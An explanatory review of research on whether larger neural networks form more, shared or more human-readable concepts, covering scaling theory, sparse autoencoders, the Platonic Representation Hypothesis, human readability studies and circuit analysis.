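In the table, a model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills, which cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. Learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much data, because each new skill is rarer than the last. Both relationships are power laws. In general, if the kth skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the remaining loss is proportional to N^(−α) for N parameters and to D^(−α/(α+1)) for D examples. The table uses α = 1.

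Real language models improve far more slowly. Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained at many sizes on the same text. The exponent α was about 0.083 for six of the models, and a seventh, the largest, did not fit the trend. With that exponent, ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 17 percent, and halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters.

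The theory explains how average loss could fall smoothly while particular abilities improve suddenly. Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen in small networks trained on data built to suit the theory, a set of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. A network usually went from failing a puzzle to solving it within a narrow range of size or amount of data, and it learned the common puzzles first, while the average loss fell smoothly.

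The pattern is less clear in language models, where the loss on some tokens drops at one particular model size but the loss on most tokens improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on several skills at once. But we would also expect gradual improvement if there were no separate skills, and they say the assumption that everything comes in discrete pieces is probably their riskiest. They tried to find the skills by grouping tokens that would change a small model's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The predicted exponent of 1.08 is within the uncertainty, but that uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the match is only weak support.

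A larger model's loss could also fall without the model forming any new concepts. According to Liu and colleagues, a wider network can store the same features as a narrower one and separate them better, which lowers its loss. Researchers have to look inside models of different sizes to tell whether the larger ones form new concepts or only separate the same ones better.

### Counting concepts in ten Pythia models

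Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, did this for ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the largest model's activations for about 26,000 exam questions. Its dictionary had 512 entries, only one of which could be active for each question. Another language model named each entry after reading the ten questions that activated it most strongly, then used the name to judge which of ten more questions activated the entry. The researchers kept the entries for which the language model made at most one mistake and matched them to nine subjects, including physics, law and history.

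Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated under 5 percent of these concepts. The 410-million-parameter model activated about 95 percent, and models with 2.8 billion or more activated over 98 percent. In most subjects, coverage rose sharply at about the same model size. Business was the exception: even the smallest models activated a few of its concepts, but coverage became stable only above a billion parameters.

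Such a sharp jump is surprising if models learn concepts in order of frequency, since the concepts of nine subjects are presumably not equally common. The method may explain the jump instead. The dictionary describes directions in the largest model, and the same concept may lie in a different direction in a smaller one. Sawmya and colleagues therefore rotated each smaller model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible, then applied the dictionary. This can detect only concepts that the largest model has, and only where the rotation aligns them correctly, so a small model could have a usable concept of physics and still score zero.

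The match between the models improves at about the model size where the jump occurs. One measure compares the angles between questions in the rotated model with those in the largest model. It was 0.34 for the smallest model, rose sharply starting at 410 million parameters, and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8 billion. A coarser measure was above 0.90 at every size, so the small models differed from the largest mainly in finer detail. But the dictionary activates only the strongest entry for each question, so even a moderate mismatch could make the same few entries strongest every time and leave the rest inactive.

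Results from different stages of training strengthen this suspicion. When Sawmya and colleagues applied the final dictionary to earlier versions of the 12-billion-parameter model, the share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. One explanation they offer is that the model was reorganising its features. That seems much more likely than the model losing a third of the concepts and then relearning them. If so, the measure can fall sharply when only the arrangement of features has changed. Some of the concepts are also odd, such as one assigned to chemistry that is called "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis".

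The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the models with 410 million parameters or more arrange exam questions much as the largest one does, but much weaker evidence that the models below that size lack the concepts.

Probes avoid the problem of rotation, because researchers can train a new one for each model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an early study of this kind, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They restricted each probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one, to find out how concentrated a feature was.

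Even the smallest model had a neuron that responded to French text. Setting that neuron to zero raised the model's loss on French by 8 percent and left its loss on other text nearly unchanged. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French by only 0.2 percent, perhaps because a network with more than 40 times as many neurons has others with a similar function.

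On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the pattern varied by feature. Facts about people, such as their occupation, had dedicated neurons only in models that were large enough. Parts of speech and common compound words were represented in much the same way at every size. Both findings fit the idea that small models already have the common features and large ones add rarer ones.

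Other features seemed to split as models grew. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting online. Splitting makes it hard to say how many concepts a model has. In this example, the count rises from one to three, but a probe limited to a single neuron would be worse at detecting words in capital letters in the larger model.

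### One concept in several notations

A higher count would also mean less if the model had a separate copy of each concept for every language, as Howe and Wingate's models seemed to have for their copied vocabularies. At least one large commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shows evidence of sharing concepts across languages. *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) cites 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced computations inside the model and found intermediate concepts that did not depend on the language of the text.

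Human languages share a lot of structure, so Yuan and Su set a harder test. They took 18 reasoning concepts, such as finding a greatest common divisor or reversing an "if … then" statement, and wrote three examples of each concept in each of six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. They recorded how five models, with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, represented the 324 texts.

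To measure how far the activations were organised by concept, the researchers compared the distances between texts with an ideal table in which two texts about the same concept are at distance 0 and all other pairs are at distance 1. The correlation peaked at 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, and at 0.20 in Mistral-7B. When the table grouped texts by form instead, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.53. In all five models, a logical argument in Python therefore tended to lie closer to unrelated Python than to the same argument in English.

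The rise from 0.10 to 0.20 does not consistently follow model size, since Llama-3.1-8B has the most parameters but scored 0.165. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and differs from the others in its training data as well as its size. The only comparison within one family is between two Qwen2.5 models, where the correlation rose from 0.126 with 3 billion parameters to 0.150 with 7 billion. Probes trained to recognise the concepts in one form identified them in another 53 percent of the time in the smaller Qwen model and 60 percent in the larger, where guessing gives about 6 percent. These differences suggest more sharing in the larger model, though they are small.

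The interventions were less encouraging. Yuan and Su replaced a model's activations for a concept in one form with its activations for the same concept in another, and counted how many of its ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Going from English to mathematical notation preserved 65 to 73 percent of them. Going from English to Python preserved only 16 to 22 percent, and the smallest model scored highest, so by this test larger models did not share more between prose and code.

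Averaging each concept over all its forms did reveal a shared part of the activations, consisting of ten directions. In those directions, the correlation with the table of concepts was two to three times as high, reaching 0.32 even in GPT-2 XL, and the correlation with form nearly vanished. A model can evidently represent a concept the same way across forms in a small part of its activations, while most of the space still depends on notation.

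### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the bolder claim that different models are forming the same concepts. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the world outside. Pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either are learning to represent the world that produced them.

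Huh and colleagues give three arguments that larger models should form more similar representations. First, the more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them, so models should have less room to differ. Second, if there is a best representation, larger networks should get closer to it and therefore to one another. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and they think this tendency gets stronger with size, which would keep a huge network from settling on a needlessly complicated one.

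The second argument depends heavily on the third. Even if one set of predictions is best, no single internal representation has to be, as the two networks that drew the same skull show. Only a bias towards simplicity would then lead large networks to the same representation, and the evidence for such a bias is mixed. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained showed it, but Howe and Wingate's did not.

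Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn to give two observations a high similarity if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The target for the similarity of a and b, apart from a constant, is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose the beach and the sea each appear in 10 percent of scenes and appear together in 5 percent. By chance they would appear together in only 1 percent, so the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 5, and its natural logarithm is 1.6. Suppose also that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Any two pictures then occur together as often as the matching descriptions do, so a network trained only on pictures has the same target as one trained only on text.

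Real pictures and texts do not correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words cannot fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which would be hard to photograph. They expect models to agree only on the information that both kinds of data contain. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, as they expected.

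"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested for convergence by first comparing 78 vision models. Those that did well on a standard set of tasks represented images similarly, while the weak ones varied more. The paper then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. It then found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of them belonged to those ten pictures. The average share is the two models' nearest-neighbour agreement.

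Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement reached only 0.16, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also cite experiments in which a single linear layer connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the pair to caption pictures. This is good evidence that simple translations can exist between models, though researchers had to train the connecting layer.

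### How much agreement chance produces

An agreement of 0.16 is easier to judge next to the figure for unrelated models. If a language model's ten neighbours were a random choice from the other 1,023 captions, each of the vision model's ten would be among them with a probability of 10/1,023. For k neighbours and n inputs, the expected agreement is

k / (n − 1)

This gives 0.0098, so 0.16 is about sixteen times the value expected by chance for a single pair of layers. The formula does not include the models' width.

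Other measures of similarity are less robust. Centred kernel alignment, a popular one, compares two models by how similar each makes every pair of inputs, not just nearest neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this measure rises with width even for unrelated representations. When a space has many more dimensions than there are inputs, random points all lie nearly at right angles to one another, so each input resembles only itself in both models and the two arrangements look alike.

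Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score when the inputs are paired at random. If the two representations effectively use d₁ and d₂ dimensions, it is

√(d₁ × d₂) / (n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs, two representations that each use 100 dimensions score 0.10 by chance, and two that each use 400 score 0.39. A researcher comparing small models with large ones could easily mistake this increase for convergence.

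Depth also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The highest of 100 independent random scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but comparing more pairs still raises the best score expected by chance.

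Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They reassigned the captions to the pictures at random, repeated the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers, and did this many times. The level that only about 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. Suppose two small models score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.45 with a threshold of 0.30. The observed score is 50% higher for the large models, but the calibrated scores are 0.22 for the small models and 0.21 for the large ones.

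Gröger and colleagues found a similar effect when they reanalysed 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but probably not on the distances between inputs or their overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on which inputs are neighbours.

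Agreement on nearest neighbours remains after the correction for chance partly because chance contributes so little to it. It is also a less demanding test of similarity. If one model stretches all its large distances without changing their order, every input keeps the same neighbours, but centred kernel alignment can fall.

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed the global trend. Its threshold depends on whichever layers use the most dimensions, even if the models match best at other layers. For three LLaMA models of increasing size, calibration changed the correlation between size and global similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, either middle or final, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four model families they tested.

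This reopens the question of global convergence without settling it in favour of the Platonic hypothesis. Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and the results also depend heavily on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before comparing models. With clipping, global similarity and nearest-neighbour agreement in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models both rose with size, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. Without it, both fell, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. Even the more robust finding, about neighbours, can therefore reverse depending on whether activations are clipped.

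### Shared neighbours without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that the comparison by Gröger and colleagues changes two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while centred kernel alignment is global and depends on them. To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores exact distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees share.

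Across the same number of model pairs, agreement on the trees remained after calibration and generally rose with capability, as did agreement on neighbours. You et al. then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the models. At a moderate setting, where a 10 percent difference in length reduces a link to 39 percent of its value, between 35 and 39 percent of the total agreement remained. At a setting ten times as strict, where a 1 percent difference reduces a link to 37 percent of its value, about 6 percent remained.

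Some of this drop is inevitable, because a stricter test can only lower the score. The rise with capability also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative. Better models agreed more on which inputs are related, but their agreement on how far apart those inputs are increased much less.

The evidence that this agreement is global is weaker than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind, so agreement between the trees mostly repeats agreement on single nearest neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but this showed no clear trend with model size.

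The number of inputs also affects the result. *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026) extended the comparison from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to a million and reports that the link between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models became weaker. With more pictures, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are much more like it. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest to a terrier might be other dogs, while among a million they might be other terriers in the same pose, and a short caption would not mention the pose.

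Shi and colleagues measured this effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. As the sets grew, the typical agreement between vision and language models on ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance agreement fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the models' agreement went from about twice the chance level to about fourteen times. Agreement was fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images. By contrast, two copies of the same Pythia model trained from different random starting points agreed about equally well at every set size, even with only ten neighbours. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad groupings but differ more on fine distinctions.

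### Agreement with people

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they have human concepts. Kim and colleagues found that models also share mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that correlations alone cannot settle what a representation is about, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose every cow in the training pictures is standing on grass. Two models could group these pictures in the same way whether they are tracking cows, grass, or anything that is either, and similarity measures would show full agreement in each case. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is also no consensus about what the models are supposed to be converging on.

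A better test would compare how models and people respond to pictures that separate the possibilities, such as a cow on a beach. Gurnee and colleagues found several such mismatches when they checked neurons on a wider range of text. One neuron that had seemed to identify hockey players appeared to respond to Canada in general. Another responded to most verbs but not to passive ones, a category few people would think of.

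Some direct comparisons with people are more favourable. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how language models represent their names, and separately by how often the colours occur together in photographs. Both arrangements were roughly similar to how people perceive colours. The photograph result is more striking because it uses no human descriptions, although people still chose what to photograph. Colour is an unusually easy case, since it has a few measurable dimensions and appears in almost every picture.

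Huh and colleagues also caution that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, and keep the designs that succeed. Existing models may therefore be more like people, and more like one another, than capable systems need to be.

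## Whether larger models are easier or harder for people to read

A model should be easier for people to read if it shares many of their concepts. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, conjectured that as models grow stronger, they become harder to read, then easier, then harder again once they pass human ability. Evan Hubinger (2019) described this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, but warned that the description was only an interpretation.

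On Olah's account, the simplest models are easy to read. A linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights show what it does. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts their task needs and use muddled substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper until models reach about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien. Hubinger suspects that this would not make models harder to read if people had AI systems to help them.

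Olah's example was a pair of image classifiers. He found InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, easier to read than the older and less accurate AlexNet. InceptionV1 is also the smaller model, with 6.8 million parameters to AlexNet's roughly 60 million, so the conjecture is about a model's strength rather than its size.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that language models show the dip in readability in the middle, known as the valley of confused abstractions. Quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he points out that tiny image models are very hard to read, but transformers with a single layer are easier to read than large ones. The post had assumed that today's large language models were still in the valley, which could explain his observation. But this makes the conjecture hard to test, because it can account for either a decline or a rise in readability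 unless someone specifies in advance where the valley ends.

In a comment on the post, Olah said that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He based it on informal observations of image models. A network with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks (a common design for images) are perhaps slightly easier than the single-hidden-layer network, AlexNet is noticeably better, and InceptionV1 is better still.

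Olah now offers several explanations for this pattern, only one of which is about capacity. The weaker models may have overfitted, memorising details of a small or easy dataset, in which case harder data made the later models readable. The later models may have less superposition. Overfitting may also cause superposition, because features that detect very specific cases are rare, and rare features can share space with little interference. The pattern may also be specific to images, or to the models Olah studied. He thinks superposition is the most important factor in language models, because their features seem much rarer than those of image models.

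### Nine image models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested with a large number of people whether larger models are easier to interpret. They had some reason to expect that scale would help, since a larger network has more units and could give more features a unit of their own. A unit here is a neuron, or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image.

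The study compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million parameters, and tested 767 randomly chosen units. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Two new images appeared between them, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit more strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. Thirty people judged each unit, and more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

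When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the more accurate models were no easier to read. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that readability did not improve than that it got worse.

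The researchers also tried synthetic images, which a program adjusts step by step until they activate the unit as strongly as possible. For every model tested, these images helped people less than photographs did, and they helped less in more accurate models.

More training data did not make the models easier to read overall either. Two of the models came in two versions, one trained on about a million labelled photographs and the other on 400 million images from the web. In the versions trained on more data, the later layers were clearly more readable than the early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the versions trained on less data, a difference that an average over all layers can hide. The comparison does not isolate the effect of data, however, because the models trained on 400 million images also learned a different task, matching pictures with captions instead of sorting them into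 categories.

The 80 percent score overstates how well people understand the units. The new images were the ones that activated each unit most and least in the whole dataset, which made the task as easy as possible. When the researchers repeated the task for two of the models, using new images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples and almost to chance with synthetic images. People had learned to recognise what a unit responds to most strongly, but not how it responds to other images.

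The study tested single units, which limits what it shows about scale. If features are in superposition, a unit can be hard to read even when every feature in the network is clear. The range of sizes was also narrow, with the largest model only 13 times the size of the smallest. Zimmermann and colleagues think larger models are unlikely to change the result, but image models with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, already existed when they wrote.

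Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a fault in the task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have been guessing, but they were right 60 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 54 percent for a vision transformer, probably because they used the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong image. The original scores were 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves ResNet-50 with 23 points and the transformer with about 26, which reverses their order.

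*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, introduces an automated score that replaces the human judges. Its accompanying page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the score reproduces the original ranking of the models. If that ranking is partly a product of the task, the score may have the same fault, and reproducing the ranking is weak evidence that the score is sound.

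Colin and colleagues designed a task with only one test image, so people could not answer by ruling out a second. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. They then showed people where each feature was active in nine images and asked them to click where it would be active in a new one. They scaled the scores so that chance is 50. A transformer trained on labelled categories scored 86. Four foundation models of similar size, trained to be useful for many tasks, scored between 71 and 80. In a separate test, people also described the foundation models' features less consistently.

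That is evidence against the idea that more capable models are automatically easier to read, and it does not depend on single units. It is weaker evidence about scale, because the foundation models differ from the others in what they were trained to do as well as in how much data they saw, and human-written labels may have pushed the supervised models towards human categories. The only size comparison is between two supervised transformers, one twice as wide as the other. The wider one scored 86 and the other 80, and people agreed slightly more about the wider one's features, but their descriptions fitted the images no better.

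Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that readability is unrelated to capability. Readability tended to be lower in the models that were better at classifying images and dividing them into regions, with correlations from −0.48 to −0.77. None of these was statistically significant, but with six models only a very strong correlation would be. A better predictor was how small an area of the image a feature responded to, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. People were poor judges of their own understanding, as they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

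### Neurons and circuits in language models

Language models have far too many neurons for people to test one by one. At the prices Zimmermann and colleagues paid, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000 ($3.60 each). In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what a neuron responds to, based on texts that activated it. A model then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone, and they scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

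The method covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Scores got worse as the model under study got larger. OpenAI suggested this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

This decline appears to be direct evidence that larger models are harder to read, but the score also depends on the explainer. Stronger explainers wrote better explanations, and people still did better than GPT-4, so some of the decline may come from GPT-4's limits. Neurons in larger models might also respond to more unrelated things, which would make the neuron a worse unit to study even if the concepts themselves were no harder to understand.

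A high score can also be misleading. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" scores well because it includes all the cases where the neuron is active, even though it also includes many where the neuron is inactive. This problem gets worse as features become more specific. If larger models have more specific features, the scores could make them look easier to read than they are.

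Researchers can study circuits instead of single neurons. A circuit is the smallest set of a model's components that reproduces its behaviour on some task. Many of these components are attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention module.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one of their four tasks, the model has to complete a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find each circuit, the researchers searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a sentence with a different answer.

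Models of very different sizes tended to solve a task the same way. For the sentence about the store, for example, some heads copy a name to the output and others make the repeated name less likely. Larger models used more components to do this, but every model except the weakest ended with about the same performance. Similarly, removing one of the French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied did much less damage in a large model than in a small one. In both cases, a larger model seems to have more components doing the same job. However, small models could already do these tasks, so the comparison leaves out whatever only large models can do.

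*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how the largest Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, does a task of that kind, answering multiple-choice questions with the letter of the right option. The model was right on 68 percent of questions, while versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters did little better than guessing. The 7-billion version had some of the knowledge but apparently could not connect the answer with its letter. It chose the right answer somewhat more often when the researchers scored the text of each option instead of its letter.

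The usual tools for finding the parts that matter were practical even on the large model, with its 70 billion parameters. A model's score for each letter is, apart from a scaling factor, a sum of contributions from its components, so the researchers could compute how much each component added to the right letter's score. Out of 5,200 attention heads and perceptrons, 45 accounted for 80 percent of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 from one question into another, the model gave the first question's answer almost as reliably as if it had been given that question.

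Describing what the heads do was harder. Some of them attend to the answer options and copy the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the signals that guide each of these heads to three dimensions without harming its performance, and proposed that the signals mean "the nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions explained only part of what the heads did. The signals seem to combine position in a list with the particular letters used. They also tried to write a head's operation as a few lines of code, and concluded that the names in the code were only roughly right.

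This result is a reason not to trust a neat description just because it works on the original test. But neither smaller Chinchilla model could do the task, so nobody can compare the same heads across sizes. Equally careful tests might show that heads in small models are just as untidy.

### How large a dictionary has to be

Sparse autoencoders allow a more systematic comparison. For a given model, one can ask how many dictionary entries it takes to reconstruct the activations to a given accuracy. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4 and on smaller models of the same design. They fixed the number of entries that could be active at once, k, and measured the reconstruction error as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation. For a dictionary with n entries, the error followed

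error = A / n^α + B

where A, α and B depend on k. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, B, is a floor that does not shrink. For GPT-4 with 50 active entries, their fitted constants give

error = 1.68 / n^0.18 + 0.19

| Dictionary entries | Error that a larger dictionary removes | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14% | 19% | 33% |
| 16 million | 8% | 19% | 27% |
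| 1 billion | 4% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 19% | 20% |

The largest dictionary Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million entries, so the last two rows are extrapolations. By this formula, even a trillion entries would leave a fifth of the variation in GPT-4's activations unexplained. Allowing more active entries lowers the floor slightly and makes a larger dictionary more effective, but people then have more parts to read in each reconstruction.

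To see how much a reconstruction error of 27 percent matters, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from the largest dictionary. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) adds that covering all of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. Many of the features the researchers had found were still hard to interpret, and some had no clear pattern.

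Larger models made the task harder in two ways. With k held constant, they needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error by less than it did for smaller models. The need for more entries suggests there is more to read. The slower improvement could mean that the activations of larger models are less like a sum of separate features. But it could also come from holding k constant. If a larger model uses more features at once, a limit of 32 active entries leaves out more of them, however clear each one is.

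Entries in a larger dictionary are not necessarily harder to read. Gao and colleagues used a program to describe entries for the smallest GPT-2 model as short patterns of words and wildcards. The descriptions generally worked best for dictionaries with many entries and few active at once. A bigger dictionary seems to divide the activations into more specific pieces that need simpler descriptions. The result comes from a single small model, so it shows how readability changes with the size of the dictionary but not with the size of the model.

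### What a larger dictionary leaves out

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggested that part of the activations might have no sparse structure for a dictionary to find, and in the extreme case might be plain noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined what the dictionaries had missed in two Gemma 2 models and one Llama model, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

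Researchers subtracted a dictionary's reconstruction from each activation and found that about half of the remainder could be predicted linearly from the activation itself. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, so it probably contained ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size while dictionary size increased by several orders of magnitude.

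A new sparse autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its entries were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part still accounted for a proportional share of the damage when the researchers put reconstructions back into the model, so it is not harmless noise. Choosing the active entries more carefully reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, but using information from dictionaries for earlier layers reduced it more.

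Curved features may be one source of the remainder. The days of the week, for example, may lie around a circle instead of along a straight direction, because they repeat. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points around a circle. As they added entries, each entry covered a shorter arc, and the total penalty kept falling gradually until dozens of entries covered the circle.

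Spending many entries on one curved feature could use up a dictionary meant to find new concepts. Suppose a circular feature is active in half of all texts, and one more entry for it reduces the error in those texts by 0.01. Another feature appears in one text out of a thousand, and an entry for it reduces the error there by 1. The extra entry for the circle lowers the average error by 0.005, while the entry for the rare feature lowers it by only 0.001, so training would refine the circle and leave out the rare feature. In a simulation where just one common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

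If real models are like this, the number of entries in a dictionary is a poor guide to the number of concepts, and a larger dictionary might mostly split concepts that a smaller one already had into finer pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath leave open whether this happens in real models. When their artificial features could also vary in strength, extra entries stopped helping early. Nobody yet knows how common the features of real models are, or what shapes they have.

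Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for signs of curvature in 844 published sparse autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. At each layer they measured how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew. They also measured the intrinsic dimension of the activations (how many independent directions one can move in from a typical point) and how sharply the activations curve. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation between layers in how much a larger dictionary helped. When blocks of neighbouring layers were left out of the fit, curvature and dimension together predicted the results for those layers better than formulas based only on a layer's depth.

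Curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real models, so one experiment used 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied independently. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell, while curvature mainly determined how much remained with the largest dictionary. Dictionaries reconstructed completely flat surfaces with almost no error. Curvature leaves error because a few straight directions can match a curved surface near one point, but the surface bends away from them. For a small distance d from that point, the gap is about half the curvature times d², so doubling the distance quadruples the gap.

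That explains why progress slows, but it doesn't show that a larger dictionary can't get below the floor. More entries can cover a curved surface in smaller patches, and halving the width of a patch cuts the gap to a quarter. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active entry could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every point. That dictionary would be useless, because giving every activation its own name explains nothing. Zaher and colleagues could estimate the floor at only six layers, and they leave open whether it would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. In practice, the floor may be the point where this method stops reducing how much people have to read.

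### More to read, or harder to read

According to Hubinger, Olah pictured translating a network into computer code that people could understand piece by piece, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the enormous core of an operating system. His optimism about large models therefore didn't depend on people being able to take in a whole model at a glance. A comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* similarly suggests that as models grow, people might be able to understand more in total, even if it is a smaller share of each model.

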